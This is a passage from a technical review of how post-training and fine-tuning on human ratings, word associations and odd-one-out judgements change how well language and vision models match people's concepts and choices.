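Studdiford and colleagues compare a map built from thousands of a model's pooled choices with one built from people's pooled choices, while Psych-201 scores each answer separately. A model that starts giving the majority's answer a higher probability could improve on the first measure and get worse on the second, like the model in the earlier example that gave "yes" a probability of 90% when only 60% of people said it.

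Binz and colleagues checked whether greater confidence could explain their result. If post-training only made a model more confident in its top answers, those answers would stay the same, and the model would predict people's choices correctly just as often. But post-trained models also predicted fewer choices correctly, so greater confidence can't be the whole explanation, though it may contribute.

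*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) lets us separate the scoring from other differences. It compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted people's decisions. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining over a sum of money, base models predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Post-trained models did better in one-round games, by 57 comparisons to 14, and in choices between two lotteries, by 62 to 28.

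Scoring does not seem to fully explain this, although the researchers did score the longer games on individual decisions, and the one-round games and lotteries on the share of people who made each choice. Post-trained models also won in the first round of the longer games, which was still scored on individual decisions. In bargaining they won 61 to 32 in round one and lost 82 to 4 from round two onwards. Their first-round leads in negotiation and persuasion were much narrower. After round one, unlike before, the model could see what had already happened in the game.

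### Trouble with the question format

Much of the gain that Studdiford and colleagues found may come from models learning to answer questions at all. They gave base models the same question as the other models, adding only "Answer:" at the end, and generated every model's words partly at random, using its default settings. A base model can easily respond to such a prompt with something other than one of the two objects.

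The scores may not reflect how much the models have learned. The base version of Gemma 3 27B has a hundred times as many weights as that of Gemma 3 270M, but it explains only 14% of the variance in the human map, compared with 9% for the smaller model. It seems implausible that a model so much larger has learned so little more about how lions, banjos and cars relate. FastText, a much smaller model that gives each word one fixed vector, matched the human map notably well, so the necessary information can't be hard to extract from text. This doubt about the scores is inferred from the researchers' figures, and they did not test it.

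Shapira and colleagues found that base models gave about 90% of their probability to valid answers when the prompt ended with the opening of a structured reply, but below 10% with looser endings. When both versions of a model received the same well-structured prompt, base models still did better than tuned ones on the longer games, by five to one. Chlapanis and colleagues also tried two base models on their property lists. With the original instructions, most of the output was unusable. With three worked examples in the prompt, both base models came closer to people than their tuned versions did with the same examples. The choice of prompt can therefore determine which version looks more human, although the researchers don't regard this as a clean test of post-training and it covered only two models.

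Question format can't explain everything, though. Linhardt and colleagues read models' choices from their vectors, without asking a question, and instruction tuning still raised agreement with the human majority from 66% to 79% for Qwen2.5 7B. Agreement rose by only one or two points for the Llama models, and no model got significantly worse. However, the base models received each word on its own, while the tuned models received it inside a chat template (the fixed text that marks a user's turn). Models often compute unusual vectors for the first token in a text, so the template may have produced some of the gain by moving the word away from the start. Running the base models with neutral text before each word would show whether it did.

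### Earlier answers in the transcript

Psych-201 probably favours base models for a similar reason. By the middle of a session, the prompt contains the instructions and dozens of the person's answers, all in the same format. Base models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so they can follow that format and pick up the participant's habits, such as being quick to reject compound words.

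The switch after round one in the bargaining games fits this explanation well. Shapira and colleagues prefer the explanation that post-training teaches models how people ought to behave, which helps them predict choices until players start to retaliate and bluff. They have some evidence for this, since in the one-round games both people's choices and post-trained models' predictions were closer to the solutions of game theory than base models' predictions were. The two explanations could both be true, and nobody has separated them for judgements about concepts. A simple test would be to score only the first answer in each Psych-201 session. If the base models' advantage disappeared, it would come mostly from reading the earlier answers.

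The main results on Psych-201 leave out the chat template that post-trained models normally use, which could have put those models at a disadvantage. But when Binz and colleagues added the template, the models' predictions got worse, so its absence did not cause the gap.

### Different tasks

Psych-201 is mostly not about concepts. It also covers gambling, learning from rewards, memory and moral dilemmas. However, the results by domain suggest that post-training damages concept use too. The loss was largest in reasoning and psycholinguistics, and the psycholinguistics domain includes judgements of how similar words are, free word associations and judgements about word meaning. It also includes tasks such as spotting real words and judging grammar, and the loss could come mainly from those, since the published results are for whole domains.

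Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of human language, and that reasoning training replaces people's habitual errors with correct answers. If so, post-training should reduce the match with people most where people often depart from the correct answer, as with "seaplane". Similarity between objects has no correct answer, only a conventional one, which is to group things by category. Studdiford and colleagues noticed that instruction tuning pulled members of the same category closer together. This would improve the match for animals and furniture, which people group in much the same way, and might do less for looser associations. In Linhardt and colleagues' triplets, for example, people matched "surfboard" with "pier", while the vectors of every base and instruction-tuned model put it closer to "toothbrush".

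The two results conflict less than they appear to. Post-training makes models much better at answering an isolated question about similarity, but slightly worse at predicting what a particular person will say next. Some of the improvement may reflect a real change in how they represent words. Nobody seems to have run the decisive comparison, which would test recent models before and after post-training on the same triplets with the same worked examples.

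### Fine-tuning an assistant

An assistant model is a reasonable starting point for fine-tuning on average ratings or a shared similarity structure, because it already answers in the right form and does no worse than its base model on most existing tests. The base model is probably better for matching response distributions or predicting individuals, and the trend across Qwen generations suggests that its advantage is growing.

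The choice also affects what an improvement means. If a fine-tuned base model went from explaining 14% of the human map to explaining 46%, it would have gained no more than Gemma 3 27B did from ordinary instruction tuning, which involved no triplets as far as anyone knows. To measure how much of a gain comes from the human judgements, a researcher could train a second copy on the same questions with the answers shuffled. The copy would learn the format without learning which things people find similar. A check that takes less compute is to give the base model a few worked examples without fine-tuning it.

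Fine-tuning an assistant may only undo some of what post-training did. An assistant that improves by 0.1 on Psych-201's scale roughly matches its base model's original score, so the researcher should report that score too. Larger gains are possible. Centaur, which was fine-tuned on an earlier, smaller version of Psych-201, improved by 0.28 on tasks outside its training data.

The researcher should test the model in the form people will use. Instruction-tuned models predicted people less well in their own chat templates than in plain text, and the difference was largest for Qwen3. A model that matches people well on plain transcripts might therefore match them less well in conversation.

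## How is a model trained on human judgements?

The same human judgements can train a model in several ways. In an invented example, forty people choose the odd one out from "candle", "lamp" and "soap". Twenty-four choose soap, probably because candles and lamps both give light. Twelve choose lamp, perhaps because candles and soap both get used up, and four choose candle. A researcher can use these answers to adjust the model's vectors, to show the model what to write, or to score what it writes. The answers can also help train a second model, which then produces many more answers of the same kind.

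### Adjusting fixed vectors

The cheapest method leaves the model's weights alone and changes only how much each part of its vectors counts towards similarity. Suppose a model describes each thing by two numbers, one for giving light and one for getting used up. Candle is (1, 1), lamp is (1, 0) and soap is (0, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity of 1 for candle and lamp, 1 for candle and soap, and 0 for lamp and soap. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these similarities into predicted choices:

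P(k is the odd one out) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

Here Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two things that remain when k is removed. The model predicts 42% soap, 42% lamp and 16% candle, while people split 60, 30 and 10. If light counts 1.79 times as much and getting used up counts 1.10 times as much, the prediction matches people's split exactly. The average surprise falls from 1.39 bits to 1.30, the lowest possible for a model that makes the same prediction for all forty people.

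*Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) proposed taking the features from a neural network and fitting only their weights. Later work uses a full linear transformation, x′ = Wx + b, which can also mix features. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that a transformation fitted to one set of similarity judgements also brought image models closer to people on two other sets, so it captures more than the quirks of one experiment. The method also works on language models. In *From Word to World*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues used word associations to change a language model's internal representations.

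A transformation can also make a model's vectors much less useful for other tasks. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) fitted one to the THINGS judgements for CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. Agreement with people's odd-one-out choices rose from 46.7% to 60.1%. But when the researchers used the transformed vectors to learn unfamiliar categories from five examples each, average accuracy fell from 67.7% to 47.6%. Only 12% of images kept the same nearest neighbour.

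This happened because THINGS triplets are random, so they nearly always contain three very different things. A choice between a lion, a banjo and a car says nothing about how a tabby differs from a Siamese cat, and the fitting procedure can scramble such fine distinctions at no cost. The researchers therefore added two penalties:

loss = (1 − α) × surprise at human choices + α × change in local similarities + λ‖W − cI‖²

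The middle term grows when images that used to be close together move apart. The last term grows as W departs from cI, a matrix that rescales every vector by the same amount. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. With both penalties, agreement with people was still 60.1%, and five-example accuracy was 69.9%, slightly better than before any training. When the researchers replaced each human choice with an object the person had not chosen, this either changed nothing or made the vectors much worse, so the benefit seems to have come from people's choices.

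### Writing the answers as text

In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher writes the record as a prompt and an answer. The prompt asks which of candle, lamp and soap is the odd one out, the recorded answer is "soap", and training raises the probability of that answer. What the model learns depends on how the researcher turns the forty people's answers into examples. With a single example that gives the majority answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives "soap" a probability of 1. With forty examples, one per person, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares of people who gave each answer, which are 60%, 30% and 10%.

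When the judgements are ratings, researchers usually have only their average. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on part of the Lancaster norms. Each prompt told the model to answer as a native speaker of English, named a word, and asked for a number from 0 to 5 for how strongly people experience it through one sense or one kind of movement. There were 25,938 examples, one for each of 2,358 words on each of the 11 scales.

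Word association tasks allow a wider choice of answers. In *Aligning large language models with human word associations for single-word semantic representation*, De Deyne, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on individual participants' answers, along with the instructions the participants had seen. They then adjusted the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, until the model's answers were as varied as people's.

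Liu and colleagues instead gave the model everyone's answers to a cue as one long list, with the most frequent first. The list for "mosquito" starts with "bite", "bug" and "itch", and much later includes "huge in canada" and "doug". Each prompt also included limits on how many words to produce, which the researchers varied at random so that the model would not just memorise patterns. The order shows the model which answers are more common but not by how much, because each word appears once whether thirty people gave it or only one.

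### Rewarding the right ranking

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and a program scores it. Liu and colleagues gave models a cue with ten associated words in random order and asked for a ranking from most to least strongly related. The reward was the Spearman correlation with the human ranking:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's position in the model's ranking and its position in people's ranking. In the candle record, people's ranking is soap, lamp, candle. If the model answers soap, candle, lamp, the differences are 0, 1 and 1, and the reward is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. If the model reversed people's ranking, the reward would be −1.

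The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compares each reward with the reward it expected for that prompt. If it expected 0.2, an answer that earned 0.5 becomes more likely and an answer that earned −1 becomes less likely. The algorithm limits the size of each step and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

objective = average reward − β × D(new model ‖ original model)

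D is the same divergence as in the Jensen-Shannon distance. A larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour.

The difficulty of the task mattered a lot. When Liu and colleagues offered four sets of words and asked which was most closely related to the cue, the untrained models were right nearly 100% of the time, so there was almost nothing to learn. When the models could associate freely, they rarely produced words that people had given, so the reward hardly ever guided them. Ranking a fixed list was between these two tasks in difficulty.

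Ranking ignores how many more people gave one answer than another. A split of 24, 12 and 4 gives the same target as a split of 15, 13 and 12, although in the second case another forty people could easily have produced a different order. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the target ranking for the cue "dislike" puts "detest" first, "orange" second and "displeasure" fourth. Probably only one or two people gave most of the words on that list, so a model that sensibly puts "displeasure" above "orange" loses reward because of noise.

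### A teacher that labels more data

THINGS contains millions of judgements but covers only 1,854 images. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain that powerful vision models fine-tuned directly on so few images immediately overfit (they learn those particular images instead of the general pattern) and forget many of their earlier skills. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) avoid these problems in three steps.

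They first make a teacher. They take SigLIP-SO400M, a Google model trained on captioned images, freeze it, and fit a linear transformation to its vectors. This small adapter has about 1.3 million adjustable numbers. THINGS records single choices, as if the candle record contained only one person's "soap". The researchers therefore fit a statistical model to all the choices, which estimates how people would have split on each triplet, and use those estimated shares as the target:

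teacher loss = average D(people's shares ‖ teacher's probabilities) + λ‖W − cI‖²

The adapter raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%.

The teacher then labels new images. The researchers used its vectors to sort ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, into 500 clusters. They made ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probability that each image was the odd one out. For example, a teacher trained on the candle record might give the sponge a 70% chance in a triplet of a lantern, a torch and a sponge, even though nobody has judged those images. Using more than ten million triplets did not further improve results on other tasks.

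Finally, the researchers train other vision models, the students, on these labels. All of a student's weights can change, but a penalty keeps them near their starting values θ₀:

student loss = average D(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

If the teacher assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for the candle triplet and the student assigns 42%, 42% and 16%, the divergence is 0.09 bits. Training reduces the divergence over all ten million triplets. This training takes several orders of magnitude less computation than training the students from scratch, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*.

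### What the vision models gained

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of odd-one-out judgements, called Levels, from 473 people. Each triplet contains three broadly different things, three things from one category, or two from one category and one from another. The table gives the range across the student models. The THINGS scores come from Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), a preprint with the same title.

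| Triplets | Before | After | Agreement among people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| THINGS | 35–51% | 60–63% | 67% |
| Levels, broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Levels, one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Levels, category boundary | 70–94% | about 93% | 89% |

The weakest model on THINGS had barely beaten guessing, which would score 33%. The gains were largest for comparisons between broadly different things, where the students ended up agreeing with the majority more often than a typical person does. The gains were smaller for comparisons within a category, and DINOv1, which had been the best model at these, did not improve. This makes sense, since the THINGS judgements contain little information about fine distinctions.

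Levels and the training triplets both use images from ImageNet, so Levels tests the students on new people but not on a new kind of image. Other datasets provide a harder test, including some in which people had dragged pictures around a screen to place similar things close together. On broad categories, the students' correlations with people rose from 0.05–0.51 to 0.66–0.76.

After training, the students were also uncertain about more of the triplets on which people hesitated. For triplets of broadly different things, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose a good deal, from between about 0 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51 according to the published article, or between 0.33 and 0.38 according to the preprint. The preprint gives the 0.48 to 0.51 range for category boundaries, so the two sets of figures are probably mixed up in the article.

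Training improved other abilities too. Given one labelled example per category, the students classified images better than before in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. DINOv2's accuracy on breeds of pets rose 2.7-fold. Every model also improved on all four robustness benchmarks, in which a classifier is trained on some members of a category and tested on others, such as different breeds of dog. On photographs that people recognise easily but models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

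Some of these improvements could come from copying a strong model rather than from human judgements. Copying is unlikely to explain the better match with people, because SigLIP without its adapter agreed with people on only 44% of THINGS triplets, compared with 51% for DINOv2. It could explain more of the gains in one-example learning and robustness. But the 2023 transformation also improved learning from a few examples, with no stronger model to copy, so the human judgements probably contributed to that gain too.

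The method gives two things the same similarity in every context. But people might group a candle with a lamp during a power cut and with soap in a gift shop. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses this by adding a context image, which changes the similarities among the other three images.

### From vision to language

All these results are about vision models. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that language models may have a similar weakness, because predicting the next word mostly requires telling likely words apart and teaches less about how they relate to unlikely ones. This is plausible, but the weakness may be smaller in language models, since even small ones produced vectors that did well on the word triplets Linhardt and colleagues used. *Aligning Video Models with Human Social Judgments via Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that even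 for short videos of social interactions, vectors made from written captions matched people's similarity judgements better than any pretrained video model did.

*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) used a method similar to the teacher method. It trained multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, using dimensions derived from people's odd-one-out choices. The models' vectors moved closer to recordings of people's brain activity, but the models did slightly worse on general tasks. A text-only version would fit an adapter to a language model's word vectors, label millions of word triplets, and train student models on them. The vision results suggest that this would help most with broad categories, which language models already handle fairly well.

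### Choices in practice

Whether to start from a base model or an assistant depends mostly on the target. Liu, Wu and De Deyne and their colleagues all started from assistants. The choice probably matters less for a linear transformation, since the model doesn't have to write an answer.

Adapters are the safer choice for small datasets, though they can still damage a model's existing abilities. Liu and colleagues first trained all the weights of their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, but the models overfitted and became worse at answering general questions, so the team switched to LoRA adapters. They stopped after one and a half passes through the data, because the loss on held-out cues had levelled off. The transformation that lowered CLIP's accuracy by 20 points was also a small addition to a frozen model. The penalty on changing CLIP's vectors was what protected its abilities.

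The number of different items seems to matter more than the number of judgements. Millions of judgements on 1,854 images were too narrow for training whole vision models, while ten million machine-made labels on over a million images were enough. Much smaller sets can work with an adapter. The video study used LoRA to train on just over 49,000 judgements of 250 clips, and the match with people improved on held-out clips too. It's hard to name a minimum for language models. Wu and colleagues cite large gains from 2,000 ratings of the age at which people learn words, but the English case described earlier gained little from the same number. A practitioner can test whether a set is large enough by training on a tenth, a third and all of the training words, and checking whether the score on held-out words is still rising.

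Running the same tests before and after training, and looking at each result separately, can show whether a model has lost abilities. Even the successful vision students got worse in 8 of the 40 one-example comparisons, which an average would hide. Comparing each word's nearest neighbours before and after training takes little effort and can give an early warning, but it requires access to the model's vectors, which aren't available for models that a company fine-tunes on its own servers, such as GPT-4o-mini. The tests should include abilities unrelated to the training data. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained models to match the spread of people's survey answers. The models matched people on new questions from the same domain, but they could also lose their creative ability, which a test of only survey questions would have missed.

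## Does training on ratings and word associations work?

Training a language model on ratings or word associations reliably makes it better at giving the same kind of answer for new words. The gains tend to be largest where the model did badly before training. Some gains carry over to other tasks, but one model's survey answers moved further from Americans' answers after it was trained on Americans' word associations.

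### When people learn a word, and how well they know it

The claim that 2,000 ratings can be enough comes largely from Sendín, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Combining the power of large language models with finetuning*. They asked GPT-4o mini at what age people learn various Spanish words. Before fine-tuning, its estimates correlated at 0.75 with the average human ratings, while human raters agreed with one another at 0.85. Fine-tuning on 2,000 ratings brought the model to about the level of agreement among humans.

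*Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) also reports better age estimates for German words after fine-tuning on 2,000 ratings. Fine-tuning helped little in the English case described earlier, perhaps because models were trained on more English text or have memorised the English norms.

Fine-tuning also improves a model's estimates of how familiar words are. Conde and colleagues raised the correlation with people's ratings of English words from 0.8 to 0.9. For German, the fine-tuned familiarity estimates were better than word frequency at predicting how people performed on vocabulary tests and lexical decision tasks, in which people say as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a real word. *AI-generated estimates of Dutch words and expressions* reports that fine-tuned estimates for Dutch correlate well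 with how likely people are to recognise a word. The German and Dutch checks are useful because they compare the model with what people do, not just with more ratings.

These results concern words more than concepts. A model could predict exactly when children learn the word "vegetable" and still never classify a tomato as one. But the results suggest that a model needs rather few examples to learn what a rating question calls for.

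### The senses and movement

In an experiment closer to concept use, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 English words. They trained a second copy on Dutch ratings of the same words' translations, for the six senses only, and a third on 800 multiple-choice questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. They then asked each copy to rate 1,572 other English words. They kept each word and its translation on the same side of the split, so the Dutch training data did not include translations of the test words.

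The table gives RSA scores, which compare the distances between words in the model's ratings with the distances in people's.

| Training | English words, 11 scales | Dutch words, 6 senses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| English ratings | 0.724 | 0.641 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.577 | 0.721 |

These large gains mostly carry over from one language to the other. The Dutch column is the fairer test of this, because both trained copies were trained on ratings for all six senses. On Dutch words, training on English ratings produced about 87% of the gain that training on Dutch ratings did. On English words, the Dutch-trained copy had an extra disadvantage because its training data included no movement ratings. Its RSA score on the five movement scales still rose from 0.105 to 0.345.

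Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's servers, without access to its internal vectors. What they call the model's "representation" of a word is the list of ratings the model gave it. If the model's ratings match people's, the distances between its lists must match too. Wu and colleagues conclude that training reorganised the model's semantic space, but the rise from 0.192 to 0.724 summarises the improvement in its ratings. It doesn't show whether the model's internal vectors became more like people's similarity judgements.

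The untrained model's scores also seem to understate how much information it had about the words. Its vision ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, although GPT-4 had matched people very well on vision when Xu and colleagues tested it on the same norms. GPT-4o-mini surely has enough information to rate apples as easier to see than justice. But a model that gave nearly every word a 4 for vision would have a correlation of about zero, whatever information it had.

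The size of the errors supports the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues measured the distance d between the model's 11 ratings of a word and people's, and converted it to a similarity of 1/(1 + d). The average similarity rose from 0.16 before training to 0.41 after training on English ratings. That is equivalent to reducing the error on every scale from about 1.6 points out of 5 to about 0.4. Ratings of 2,358 words can't have taught the model much about 1,572 different words. More likely, the model learned how the raters used the scale and applied that to what it had learned before this training. Worked examples in the prompt might have produced part of the same gain, but the untrained model was given none.

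The researchers' main argument for a reorganisation is that training changed which words the model rated well. When the words are ranked by how closely the model's ratings matched people's, their order before training has almost no correlation with their order afterwards (−0.05). This would also happen if training only taught the model how to use the rating scale, because the large errors from misusing it would disappear and the small errors that remained would fall on other words.

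The correlation for taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56, while seven of the 11 scales ended above 0.8. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak result for taste to the low variance of the ratings. Most words score below 1, which gives the model little to learn from. The gain for hand movements is unclear because the paper gives the untrained model's correlation as 0.51 in one place and 0.14 in another.

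Low variance also lowers the noise ceiling, the best score possible given random error in the human ratings, so the model may have learned more about taste than 0.56 suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that the average human ratings have a random error of 0.25 points. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the ceiling is √[1.44/(1.44 + 0.0625)] = 0.98. If their standard deviation is only 0.3, the ceiling is √[0.09/(0.09 + 0.0625)] = 0.77, and a score of 0.56 is 73% of it. Reporting a ceiling for each scale would show how much of the shortfall is due to the model.

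The copy trained on multiple-choice questions barely improved. On five of the 11 scales it was no better than the untrained model, though its correlation for touch rose from 0.32 to 0.53 (training on English ratings raised it to 0.83). Wu and colleagues conclude that the form of the training task is critical. That may be right, but this copy was trained on 800 examples and the English-trained one on 25,938. The questions also have correct answers, whereas the ratings record how strongly people experience something. A cleaner experiment would use the same human ratings and the same number of examples in both formats.

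### Word associations

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on word associations from the Small World of Words, given by American respondents in English and mainland Chinese respondents in Mandarin. They held out a tenth of the cues for testing. Their main measure, Precision@5, is the share of a model's first five associations that are also among people's top answers. They also used published norms to rate how concrete the associated words were. In these norms, "sadness" scores 1.82 and "tears" 4.56. The table gives the results of supervised training, in which the model learned to write out people's associations.

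| Test | Precision@5 before | After | Concreteness before | After | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, Llama | 0.754 | 0.875 | 3.38 | 3.58 | 3.64 |
| English, Qwen | 0.633 | 0.761 | 3.37 | 3.54 | 3.64 |
| Mandarin, Llama | 0.260 | 0.689 | 3.37 | 3.58 | 3.66 |
| Mandarin, Qwen | 0.481 | 0.689 | 3.39 | 3.52 | 3.66 |

Training raised precision@5 by 16–20% in English and by 43–165% in Mandarin. Before training, Llama predicted Mandarin associations far less well than Qwen, but afterwards the two performed about equally well. In English, where the models already gave most of the common answers, training helped more with the rarer ones. Llama's precision over its first 40 associations rose from 0.295 to 0.437.

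Training closed between about half and three-quarters of the gap in concreteness between the models' associations and people's. For the cue "emotions", people give words like "feelings" and "sadness" but also "tears", while the models mostly give abstract words such as "empathy" and "love". The comparison is a little rough in English, because 14% of the trained Llama's associations had no concreteness rating, against 6% of people's.

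Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for ranking associations in the human order, helped much less. The correlation between the models' rankings and people's rose by about 0.03 in three of the four cases and by 0.015 in the fourth. These small gains are perhaps unsurprising, given how noisy the lower part of the target ranking is.

De Deyne and colleagues trained the same Llama model on individual people's word associations. After training, people's most common association with a cue word typically ranked first among the model's answers, up from third before. The distribution of the model's answers matched people's almost as well as a fresh human sample would. The model also became more likely to produce short, frequent and concrete words, as people do. The tests included newly collected, unpublished answers, which the model can't have memorised.

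Older models did much worse. In *How Human-Like Are Word Associations in Generative Models?*, Vintar, Brglez and Žagar (2024) fine-tuned three T5 models, which are mostly smaller as well as older, on Slovene and English associations. The models' answers overlapped very little with people's. But when the researchers sorted a sample of answers by type, such as links of meaning or form, the models produced a similar mix to people. The models had apparently learned the general types of association people make but not the specific ones, so the results of fine-tuning probably depend heavily on what a model has learned beforehand.

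### Word recognition and similarity

De Deyne and colleagues also tested whether training on associations helps predict other behaviour. They built a network of words by linking each cue to the trained model's answers. A word is central in such a network if many cues lead to it. Earlier work had found that the network built from people's associations predicts how fast people recognise a word or read it aloud, and that people tend to judge words with similar links as similar.

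The trained model's network predicted recognition and reading times almost as well as the human network did, and substantially better than the untrained model's. Its predictions of people's similarity judgements were often the best among those De Deyne and colleagues compared. Their conference abstract gives no correlations for these tests, so it's hard to say how large the improvements were.

This is the most encouraging evidence that training on one kind of judgement helps with another. The test is still quite close to the training task, because the researchers calculated similarity from the model's associations instead of asking it which words are similar. Human associations were already known to predict these measures, so a good enough copy of them should too. Word frequency could also explain part of the result, since people recognise common words faster and training made the model prefer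 common words. It would help to know how much of the improvement remains after accounting for frequency.

### From associations to values

Survey questions are much less like the training data. Liu and colleagues gave their models 221 questions from the World Values Survey and compared the models' probabilities with the answers of about 2,600 Americans and 3,000 Chinese people. (Whether a national average is a fair target is a separate problem.) The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' probabilities and people's answers, so lower is better.

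| Survey and model | Untrained | Supervised training | Ranking reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, Llama | 0.324 | 0.392 | 0.288 |
| US, Qwen | 0.388 | 0.355 | 0.353 |
| China, Llama | 0.459 | 0.421 | 0.334 |
| China, Qwen | 0.415 | 0.325 | 0.374 |

Seven of the eight trained models moved closer to people's answers. The best one for China, Qwen with supervised training, matched untrained models about ten times its size, which scored 0.328 and 0.333. Surprisingly, learning what people associate with words like "mosquito" affected answers about religion or bribery.

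The exception is Llama with supervised training on American associations. Its distance from American survey answers rose from 0.324 to 0.392, about level with untrained Qwen. Liu and colleagues suggest that American associations added less because the models had already been trained on so much English, and that the diversity of the US makes American answers harder to match. These reasons could explain a small gain but not a loss. The same training had clearly improved the model's associations, so better associations do not guarantee better survey answers.

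On the Chinese survey, the ranking reward improved Llama's distance by 0.125 but hardly changed its associations. Supervised training changed its associations greatly but improved the distance by only 0.038. If the models' values shifted because they had learned Chinese associations, we would expect supervised training to have improved the distance more. Qwen fits that explanation better, since supervised training improved both its associations and its distance the most.

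Some of the improvement may come from lower confidence. Liu and colleagues give five example questions. Before training on Chinese associations, Llama gave its preferred answer a probability of at least 93% on all five. Supervised training lowered its confidence but never changed its preferred answer. On whether heaven exists, for example, its probability of "yes" fell from 97% to 85%, while 12% of Chinese respondents said "yes". By the formula given earlier, this change alone reduces the distance from 0.80 to 0.66, although the model still strongly favours an answer that few of those respondents gave. Raising the untrained model's temperature, which would also lower its confidence, would show how much of the gain is possible without training.

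Qwen's answers changed more deeply, with its preferred answer switching on four of the five questions. The researchers had chosen these five questions to illustrate its shift. Asked to choose between freedom and equality, Qwen gave freedom 83% before training and 33% after, close to the 34% of Chinese respondents who chose it. On the frequency of bribes, it overshot, giving "frequently" 67%, compared with the 36% of Chinese respondents who chose that answer.

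Liu and colleagues also picked out the 50 questions on which Americans and Chinese people differ most. Qwen's answers were closer to the Chinese ones on 13 of these before training on Chinese associations, and on 25 after supervised training. Llama's total rose from 20 to 24. Qwen's shift is large, but it still gave answers closer to the American ones on half the questions. Training another copy of Qwen on the same Chinese words, with the associations shuffled between cues, would help to show whether the shift came from the associations or from more training in Chinese.

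### A better match without human judgements

Training can also bring a model closer to people without using human judgements as targets. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) point out in *Concept Training for Human-Aligned Language Models* that ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting the exact next word. If a text reads "this website is safe to browse", a model that predicts "visit" gets no credit, even though "visit" means nearly the same thing here.

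Their method gives credit for the whole set of words that would fit. For each noun, verb or adjective that is a single token, Llama 3.1 8B lists its 200 most likely next words, and the instruction-tuned version of the same model picks out those that could replace the original without changing the meaning. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, had earlier relied on outside resources for such sets. The training loss combines the two kinds of credit:

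loss = (1 − λ) × [−log p(exact word)] + λ × [−log Σ p(words in the set)]

Suppose the model gives "browse" a probability of 10%, "visit" 15% and "search" 5%. Its loss is 3.32 bits if only "browse" counts as correct, and 1.74 bits if any of the three words does. Training on "browse" alone would raise its probability at the expense of "visit", while training on the set only requires the three words' total probability to rise.

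Zhang and colleagues trained adapters on 2,000 short web texts, which took about an hour and a half on one GPU. They then compared the cosine similarity of the models' vectors with people's ratings of word or sentence pairs. These are the correlations for the 8B model.

| Test | Untrained | Exact words (λ = 0) | Word sets (λ = 1) | Random sets (λ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEN (related words) | 0.359 | 0.382 | 0.436 | 0.081 |
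| WordSim353 (related words) | 0.238 | 0.248 | 0.301 | 0.070 |
| SimLex-999 (similar words) | 0.155 | 0.157 | 0.162 | −0.011 |
| STS-B (similar sentences) | 0.601 | 0.597 | 0.646 | 0.163 |

The column for exact words is the fair baseline, because those models were trained on the same texts. Training on word sets raised scores by about 0.05 over this baseline on three of the tests. It added almost nothing on SimLex-999, which counts only near-synonyms as similar, even though the training data consisted of words that a model had judged interchangeable. Perhaps words that fit the same gap, like "browse" and "search", are too loosely related to help with that test. The comparison with random sets shows that the content of the sets matters, but random sets are a weak baseline, because training on them alone ruined the model's ability to predict words.

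Nobody rated or compared anything for this method, so a gain of this size after fine-tuning on human judgements would not by itself show that the judgements were needed. The method still involves human influence, because the model that picked the sets had learned from human writing and had been through instruction training.

A later version of the paper covers nine models and adds a less encouraging test. Zhang and colleagues trained the models further on 50,000 sentence triplets, each containing a sentence, one that follows from it and one that contradicts it. This training pulls the vectors of the first two together and pushes the contradicting one away. On nine tests of sentence similarity, Llama 8B without the word-set training went from 52.5 to 82.4 (out of 100), and the version trained on word sets went from 52.9 to the same 82.4. Training on random sets had damaged a small Qwen model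 so badly that it scored 18.9, but the sentence training raised its score to 79.9, level with its undamaged counterpart.

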